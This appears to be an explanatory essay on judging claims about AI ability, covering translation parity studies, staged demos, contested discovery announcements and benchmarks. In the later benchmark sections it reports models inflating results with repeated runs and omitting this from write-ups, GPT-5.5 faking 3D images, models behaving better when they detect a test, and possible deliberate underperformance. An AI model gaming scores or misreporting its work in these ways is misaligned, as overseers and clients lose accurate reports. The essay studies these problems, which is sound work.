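| Original language | Raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
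| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Three researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |
| Chinese | Two professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points higher on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant lead. The lead disappeared for sentences originally written in English, and fell just short of significance for all the sentences together (p = 0.06).

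The re-tests don't fully agree. Läubli and colleagues used only articles originally written in Chinese, yet their translators still showed no preference when they compared single sentences for meaning. Their sample was much smaller than Microsoft's, so it could have missed a modest difference. Both groups found that the human translation was better when the text was originally Chinese and the raters had context.

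Some of the human translations were also poor, which made parity easier to reach. The English headline "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles) became "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA" after human translation into Chinese and back. Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which both professionals preferred. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output. Microsoft had told its translators to work from scratch, but Hassan and colleagues complained that crowd workers often relied on online translation.

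### Professional and non-professional raters

The professionals saw a much wider gap between the human and machine translations than the bilingual researchers did. They also agreed with each other more, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.13 for the researchers. Toral and colleagues conclude that people without training in translation overlook subtle errors, which is plausible, but they had only five raters. Native language may also account for part of the difference, because all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, whereas one of the two professionals was a native English speaker.

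Even the professional translators in Läubli's study missed the gap when they compared single sentences with the Chinese source, because isolated sentences contained little of the evidence they needed.

### What outsiders could check

Microsoft's claim was overstated, but outsiders could find out why within five months because Hassan and colleagues had released their system's translations, the new human translations and every rater's scores. Hassan also commented on a draft of the critique by Toral and colleagues. In 1954, by contrast, the public saw only twelve of the sentences, and nobody outside the project could try the program on a new text.

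Microsoft also did not train its system on the test sentences, though WMT had published them with a translation in 2017. The team reported automatic scores on these sentences for 25 versions of its system, and the three versions that went to the raters had the highest scores. Choosing versions this way can slightly inflate a system's results, but it fits the system to the test far less than Garvin's codes for particular sentences did.

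Toral and colleagues recommended that testers use texts originally written in the source language, show raters whole documents, hire professional translators as raters and commission the human translations from experienced professionals. After WMT's 2019 contest led to claims of "super-human" translation, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined them.

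### How systems compared with people in 2025

By 2025 WMT had adopted most of these recommendations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, most built on large language models. The organisers collected recent texts in their original language and commissioned translations from professional agencies. For most languages, raters marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100, with the rest of the document in view.

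WMT sorts the entries for each language pair into groups by whether their scores differ significantly. The human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system for 14 pairs.

These results seem to support parity for many languages, but they look different when sorted by who did the rating. The table covers the 13 language pairs for which Kocmi and colleagues list the human translation's group.

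| Raters | Human translation in the top group | Human translation in a lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | English to Chinese |
| Selected crowd workers | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian |
| University linguists, researchers and students | None | English to Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian |

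The human translation reached the top group in five of the six pairs that professional translators or linguists rated, but in only one of the other seven. This fits Toral and colleagues' 2018 findings. For German to English, *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) similarly reports that crowd workers tended to favour literal machine translations over human ones that departed from a reference translation.

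The pattern does not prove that the raters caused the difference, because the language pairs also differ in how much training text exists and in which agency did the human translation. The English–Russian human translation, for example, got the lowest score of the 13 in an automatic quality check, so it may have been easy to beat. A system that outranks the human translation at WMT has done better than one agency's work, which may not be the best a professional could do.

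Some gaps are large, whatever the explanation. The human translation into Icelandic beat the best system by 20 points. For English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best entry averaged 11.5 out of 100, although the four raters disagreed too much for the exact figure to be reliable.

### Kinds of text

In the pairs where a system outranked the human translation, its scores varied with the kind of text:

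| Best system, from English | Fiction | Social media | News | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Chinese | 98.3 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| To Czech | 96.1 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 87.7 |
| To Russian | 94.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 77.0 |
| To Serbian | 98.6 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| To Ukrainian | 95.2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

Speech was hard, probably because the systems received automatic transcripts with mistakes, though they could also use the recordings. The high scores for fiction are more surprising, since literature is the usual example of what a machine could never translate. But the English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that raters looking for errors may give a high score to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice.

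Fiction also had the advantage that the organisers did not filter it for difficulty, because they had too little to choose from. For news, social media and speech, they used a program that predicts from the original text how hard a passage will be to translate. They kept the hardest passages and checked by hand that these were not simply garbled.

WMT's organisers chose hard texts because easy ones can hide a real difference between human and machine translation. Suppose that a human translator makes a serious error in 10 per cent of hard sentences and a system in 30 per cent, and that neither makes any in easy sentences. In a test of 300 sentences, 30 of them hard, the human would make about 3 errors and the system about 9, a difference that could be due to chance. If all 300 were hard, they would make about 30 and 90, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This difference matters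 to someone translating a contract, though it may not matter to someone whose texts are mostly easy. Because the test texts are hard, WMT's scores for news, social media and speech probably understate how well systems translate ordinary text.

For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, with a score of 90 or more, but even the best single system often scored lower. A presenter who picked the best translation of each passage could therefore give an almost flawless demonstration.

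Automatic scores were misleading too. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair when programs did the scoring, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had published the automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a scoring program to choose between them. Some entrants had also trained their systems to score well on one of the measures in the ranking, a problem that affects AI benchmarks in other fields too.

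### Remaining weaknesses

The best systems of 2025 still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Several could not reliably translate a whole document while keeping its paragraphs intact. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 managed this for 97 per cent of the material and Anthropic's Claude 4 for 68 per cent. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

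Machine translation was still weak on terminology in 2026. A contest on English–Turkish scientific texts gave entrants an expert glossary, and according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), models fell "well behind human experts" in following its terms. A small model trained for the task corrected whole translations better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

The organisers have continued to make the tests harder. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the next WMT, held in Budapest in October 2026, would add languages with few speakers, such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and that the texts would come with additional instructions on how to translate them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a way for raters to judge several translations at once. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes texts for detecting systems that refuse to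 translate, add material or make things up. Refusal is a new kind of failure that came with the use of chatbots as translators.

Professional translators use these systems but check the results. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, interviewed 19 of them in January and February 2026. Many were willing to use AI tools but thought only people trained in translation should do so, because only they could catch the errors. The interviewees were volunteers with a stake in the answer, though the test results give their view some support. However, customers who compare prices, as ALPAC did, may accept a somewhat worse translation if it costs almost nothing. Chechelnitsky and colleagues cite a British survey of 787 members of a translators' trade organisation, in which 36 per cent reported job losses from AI.

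## Public demonstrations of frontier AI

Chechelnitsky's translators could test AI tools on their own texts. But the public often first sees frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, in a film, a stage show or an announcement from the company that built it. Although these systems can do far more than the IBM 701, the presenters still decide what the audience sees.

### What chosen successes can prove

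Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time and its makers film 40 separate attempts. On average they will get 12 successes (40 × 0.3), and the probability of getting at least ten is about 0.80, so they can probably release a film of ten successes by a robot that usually fails. If they filmed only ten attempts, the probability that all ten would succeed would be about six in a million (0.3¹⁰).

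Ten successes are much better evidence if the makers announce ten attempts in advance and show every one. The probability that a system with failure rate f completes n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n, so n unselected attempts without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is about 5 per cent for 60 attempts and 1 per cent for 300. For ten attempts the approximation is rough and the exact limit is 26 per cent, so even an honest demonstration with ten successes in ten attempts is compatible with a system that fails a quarter of the time.

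The calculation also assumes that the attempts are typical of the work the system will do. In IBM's 1954 demonstration they were not, because Garvin had fitted the codes to the sentences being translated. IBM reported more than sixty smooth translations, which would put the failure rate below 5 per cent if the sentences had been a random sample of Russian.

Hand-picked successes can show that a system has worked at least once, but not how often it works. Whether an audience needs to know the success rate depends on the task. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, but a robot that serves drinks has to succeed with nearly every glass.

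### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published *Hands-on with Gemini*, a video introducing its new AI model. A person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures, and a voice responds as if the model were watching and listening. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers (Deseret News, 2023).

When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked how Google had made its Gemini demo video, a spokesperson said that staff had filmed the footage first, then prompted the model with still frames from it and written text. The voice heard talking to Gemini was reading out those written prompts, according to Olson's column, which is quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo*. Assembly adds that the researchers picked the best exchanges and edited them together.

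Google had published some of the real prompts in a blog post, and Gizmodo (2023) noticed that they were longer and more careful than the video implied. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and the model recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors. According to the blog post, Google gave the model pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and hinted that it was a game.

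Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" apart from the shortening. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, pointed critics to the blog post, according to Android Authority. Their defence holds for the narrow claim that the model gave such answers to some prompts. But the video showed different prompts, and following a moving hand is much harder than naming a game from three pictures and a hint.

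Like IBM's caveats about vocabulary in 1954, the note under the video was true but drew attention to the wrong limits. It mentioned speed and length, which suggested everything else was as it appeared. Outsiders also could not try the exchanges themselves, because Google had probably used Gemini Ultra, a version it had not yet released.

Google's Gemini video misled viewers about what the model could do in December 2023. It was a reasonable forecast, though, because Google has since released assistants that respond to live video and speech.

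### Tesla's robot bartenders

Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, at an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. Robots mingled with guests, and at least one served at the bar. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reported that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions, although the robots could walk without outside control. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this help in his webcast remarks.

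Tesla only partly hid the operators. Some guests noticed them, and in one video a robot bartender's voice acknowledges that a human is assisting. Days later, the Tesla engineer Milan Kovac confirmed that people had helped "to some extent", according to Benzinga's *Tesla Engineer Admits Optimus Robots Were 'Human Assisted To Some Extent'*. Tesla also had a good reason to use operators, since a heavy machine in a crowd can hurt someone.

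The event showed that the robot's body worked, since its hands could hold a glass and pour a drink under an operator's control. But it gave no evidence that software could run the bar, which a buyer would want to know. A robot that needs a remote operator replaces one worker with another, much as the Air Force's translation computer still needed post-editors who knew Russian.

Fortune (2025) recalled the event a year later, after Musk had described another video, which showed Optimus practising martial arts, as "AI, not tele-operated". He may well have been right, but viewers could not confirm this from the video, because a remotely controlled robot can make the same movements.

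### Two success rates for humanoid robots

A measured success rate is more useful to a buyer than a film, provided it is clear what the rate covers. Two very different rates for humanoids appeared in the same month. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reported 96 per cent success for a robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, reported that the best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

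| | Google DeepMind | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Real | Simulated |
| Work | Picking and packing car parts | Ten tasks |
| Model | Built to control robots | General-purpose language model |
| Who reported the result | The model's developer | An outside firm |
| Success | 96 per cent | 61 of 100 episodes |

The 35-point gap does not measure how much better Google's model is, because neither model did the other's tasks and any of the differences in the table could account for much of the gap. It is even unclear whether some of those differences raised or lowered the scores. For example, a simulated robot never has a worn joint or a slippery part, but a simulator can also get friction wrong and make gripping harder than it really is.

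A production line is easier for a robot than most settings because similar parts keep arriving in similar positions and engineers can adjust the system to them. METEO, the Canadian system for translating weather forecasts, benefited from the same kind of regularity. This regularity doesn't undermine the 96 per cent figure if the robot is going to work on that line, but it does if somebody quotes the figure as the success rate of humanoid robots in general.

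A percentage is also more precise when it is based on more attempts. A robot that succeeds 24 times in 25 might have a true success rate as low as about 80 per cent, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 would put it between about 95 and 97 per cent. For the simulated humanoid, 61 successes in 100 would mean a true rate of roughly 51 to 70 per cent if all the episodes were independent, but they came from only ten tasks. A model that nearly always succeeded at six tasks and hardly ever at the other four would have about the same total as one that succeeded 61 per cent of the time at every task, but the two would be useful for different things.

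A robot with a 96 per cent success rate that handles 1,000 parts in a shift fails with about 40 of them. How acceptable that is to a factory depends on whether the robot detects its failures, as METEO usually did, and on how long a person takes to fix each one.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

When a company announces that its system has made a discovery, the danger is that it misdescribes what the system did. The system's success rate hardly matters, because the company claims only one success.

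The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and records which are solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed a problem the site listed as open into ChatGPT, which found a published paper that already solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven.

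eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* follows what happened to this result online. Sellke posted that GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

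Much of the trouble came from the word "open". The Decoder explained that on Bloom's website it means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Newspapers in 1954 had similarly inflated Dostert's forecast, but Weil, unlike the reporters, worked at the company and could have asked Sellke what the model had done.

Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". But according to Sawhney, ChatGPT's answer indicated that there was a reference. Weil's post omitted the credit to earlier mathematicians that the model's answer had included.

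Finding the papers was also useful, since Bloom had not known of them. Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, according to a web page that the mathematician Terence Tao started. Most of this was still literature search, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into a solution. Weil's claim about those ten problems was false, but anyone who concluded that models could only look things up would have underestimated what AI was about to do in mathematics.

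### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents, copies of the model that each work through a task, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with making the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

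The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). One system had an enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA. Anthropic compared this to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and which is now the basis of a widely used gene-editing method.

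Presenting the most interesting of 20 reports is fair if the claim is only that this system exists. Readers would need to know what happened to the other 19 before deciding how far to trust such reports in general.

The announcement made several claims, some better supported than others. The strongest is that the repeats exist, because anyone with the sequences can look for them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, also found that the row of repeats produces separate short RNA molecules when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, so the row probably has a function.

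The system's function is unknown. Yoon and colleagues wrote that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out. The system resembles CRISPR in its layout, but nobody has shown that it can edit genes, so some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. The dispute is partly about the word. Both steps were necessary with CRISPR. Biologists noticed its repeats in 1987 and took about twenty years to show what they were for.

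Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim that the system was new. He said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story (Hunt, 2026), quoted him as saying that it was "essentially the same finding". Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work on the system. Both statements can be true, because Mestre's team had not published. Outsiders cannot check his claim unless he releases dated drafts.

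Claude's share of the work is the hardest thing to check. Yoon and colleagues write that records of the agents' sessions show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA directly. They also describe a search "without human intervention", followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The paper's title uses the word "autonomous", but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote more cautiously that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

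Complete session records would show what the agents did after they received their instructions, but not what Anthropic's biologists already knew when they chose to search reverse transcriptases, or what the model had learned in training. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied.

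Mestre's team had also shared its unpublished research with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biologists could not read them. This may be true, but only someone with access to the company's internal records could confirm it.

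### The Riemann hypothesis and the curve seeds

Two other announcements from Anthropic that autumn were at least as striking, and outsiders confirmed the central claim of each within weeks.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

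Nobody had to read the proof, because it was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. People still have to confirm that the file states the right theorem and adds no assumptions, but the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both the proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

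None of these checks depended on Anthropic's honesty. The proof would be equally correct if Claude had failed a thousand times first, or if it had given Alpöge far more or less help than the company suggested. But the checks cannot show who contributed what. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His account is credible, but it rests on his word.

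The other announcement was the solution to a puzzle in cryptography. Widely used US standards for encryption and digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, whose designers derived them from starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about. Others had searched for a joke phrase that would produce the seeds, because an NSA employee remembered there being one.

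Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that Claude had found where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

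This kind of answer is hard to find, but anyone can easily check it by starting the same generator at the same clock value and seeing whether it produces the published seed. A match could not realistically be luck, even after a very long search. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. If a searcher tried a wrong generator with every second of ten years as its starting point, about 315 million values, the chance of hitting a given seed would still be less than one in 10³⁹.

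The match makes a backdoor much less plausible, because seeding the generator from the clock left the agency little freedom to choose. The match does not confirm that Claude took under half an hour or worked without hints.

### Checking without trusting the presenter

A press release can include claims about whether a proof is correct and how long Claude took to find a seed's origin, but readers have very different means of checking them.

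| Claim | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| A proof is correct | Run the proof checker and read what the theorem states |
| A seed came from a certain generator | Run the generator |
| A pattern exists in viral DNA | Look for it in the sequences |
| A result is new | Search the literature, which will miss unpublished work |
| The AI did most of the work | Study complete records, if the developer releases them |
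| Nobody was operating the robot | Inspect the robot and its connections during the event |
| A system succeeds 96 per cent of the time | Run it on cases the developer did not choose |

A company can help by publishing material it could have withheld. Google's blog post showed how far the Gemini video departed from the real prompts, and Yoon and colleagues' account of their two phases is the best evidence against calling the whole enzyme study autonomous. In both cases the company's more technical document was more accurate than its publicity, though far fewer people will have read it.

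A film or a finished result does not show how often the system failed, so an outsider who wants to know its success rate has to run it. The developer can refuse to allow this, as Lukjanow's demonstrators did at Teddington in 1961. Once a company sells access to a model, customers can try their own cases and count the failures, although the version sold may differ from the one demonstrated. Comparing many models also requires agreement on the cases and on what counts as a success, which benchmarks are meant to provide.

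## Benchmark scores as evidence of ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the texts and raters in WMT's translation contest. Every system attempts the same tasks, and failures lower its score. A robot's makers can leave 30 failed attempts out of a film, but a model that fails 30 of 100 benchmark tasks scores 70 per cent. If the testers keep the tasks secret, developers cannot prepare for each one in advance, the way Garvin prepared for his sentences in 1954.

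Developers may still be free to choose which version of a model to enter and which scores to publish. A success rate on a benchmark applies to other work only if that work is similar to the benchmark's tasks.

### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, became the best-known ranking of chatbots. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Because users keep submitting new requests and there is no fixed set of tasks, a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers.

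In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, because each version gets a limited number of votes. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about two standard errors too high. If the versions also differ in quality, their scores vary more, and choosing the highest raises the developer's score further. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A model with a lead of that size wins about 64 per cent of votes against the lower-scoring model.

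Companies that test more also collect more of the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7 per cent between them. To measure the data's effect, they trained a model on different proportions of it. Raising the proportion from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the Arena's requests. The gain was large, but it does not show that the model improved at anything other than the kind of request it had trained on.

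Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were competing on the Arena, and they disclosed this. The Arena's operators disputed the study, replying that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This answers the charge of favouritism only if every company knew about the option, and the study describes the policy as unstated. It does not solve the statistical problem, because the best of 27 scores is too high even if every company may enter 27 versions. The part of the excess due to luck shrinks as the released model collects new votes, but the company keeps the advantage of having picked the version that best suits the voters.

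Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently. Even if it did, a high rank would mainly show that voters like a model's answers. Voters do not have to check whether an answer is correct, and Oettinger's warning about smooth translations applies to smooth answers too.

### Experienced programmers with AI tools

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has measured both how well models score on software tasks and how much they help people at work. In early 2025 the two kinds of measurement gave conflicting results.

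Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for a randomised trial. They completed 246 tasks in established software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The results are easiest to compare for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

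| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown was probably real but its size is uncertain.

On METR's benchmark, meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, according to estimates METR (2026) updated in January. Both findings can be right, because the benchmark uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, while the programmers worked in large projects with standards that an automatic test may not cover. The programmers also already knew the code well, which left less for an AI tool to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, including the size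 of the projects and the programmers' experience with AI tools.

The programmers' estimates of how AI affected their working time were off by more than the effect itself. Even after finishing the tasks, they believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Praise from even expert users therefore cannot replace a benchmark.

In late 2025 METR repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

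These figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Others were running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models do speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial could no longer show by how much. The 19 per cent slowdown is still a sound result for experts working on code they knew in early 2025, but it is not evidence about the tools of late 2026.

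High scores don't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. That standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it can still save its users time.

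### Results that the models wrote up

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do research without help, from the first idea to the final write-up. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

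In a shorter article with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) explain how the models worked. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the gain, but its method made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar amounts of time, and leaving out improvements that broke the terms of the task, reduced this to 15 per cent. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye count Fable 5's result as no improvement.

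Both models had made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Training involves randomness, so scores vary between runs, and the best score from many runs will look like progress even if the method does nothing. Publishing the best of 27 chatbots has the same effect. Records of the models' work show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

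The write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate. They caught it because they had the records as well as the write-ups, and they point out that a person would have to check all of a model's research carefully. That checking reduces the saving from using a model, as post-editing reduced the saving from machine translation.

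The test is good evidence that these two models could not be trusted to report their own results. It is weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing research, because Epoch used only one paper as its target. Published methods are also the ones that worked, and many human researchers with the same computing time would probably have failed to match this one.

### When a model recognises a test

Newer models did better on Epoch's task, but they had probably seen the paper in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning its source. Its score is evidence that it could carry out part of a known method, but not that it could invent one. Current models have probably also seen Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen in training, which makes it a weaker test of their ability.

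A model that knows none of the answers can still recognise that it is being tested. METR reports that AI systems are typically aware of being tested, and that they can and do behave better as a result. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will break a rule to finish a job.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real work, but never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies nine tests out of ten, the testers will see it break the rule in only 1 per cent of tests (0.1 × 0.1). Running thousands more tests will make their estimate more precise, but no closer to the 10 per cent that users will experience.

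Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested, because recognising a test isn't enough to solve a hard new problem, so a correct answer is still evidence of ability. But a model that recognises a test might also do worse on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability. METR is considering more realistic simulations, though it is unsure they are feasible, and ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. It may also study how companies could investigate worrying behaviour in actual use, where there is no test to recognise.

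### Paid freelance projects

Despite all these problems, ignoring benchmark scores altogether would have been a serious mistake over the past year. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, avoids several of these problems by using work that people had already been paid to do.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an index that tests AI on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

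When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. The number of acceptable results thus rose from 6 to about 99. Chance could move the latest score by about six points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

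The scores depend heavily on the judges. The index's developers tried replacing the human judges with AI judges, which overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, and only someone who opened the 3D file could tell they were fake. The AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the right order, but a client who relied on their scores would have expected far more usable work than GPT-5.5 could deliver.

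Some of the increase came from changes in how the models were tested. In the July tests, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 cost more to run, so it had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. It attempted only 218 projects before US export controls interrupted the testing, but counting the other 22 as failures would still give it the highest score, 14.6 per cent.

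These differences make it hard to say how much better one model is than another. They matter less to a client, who buys the finished work and does not care whether its quality comes from the model or its AI critic.

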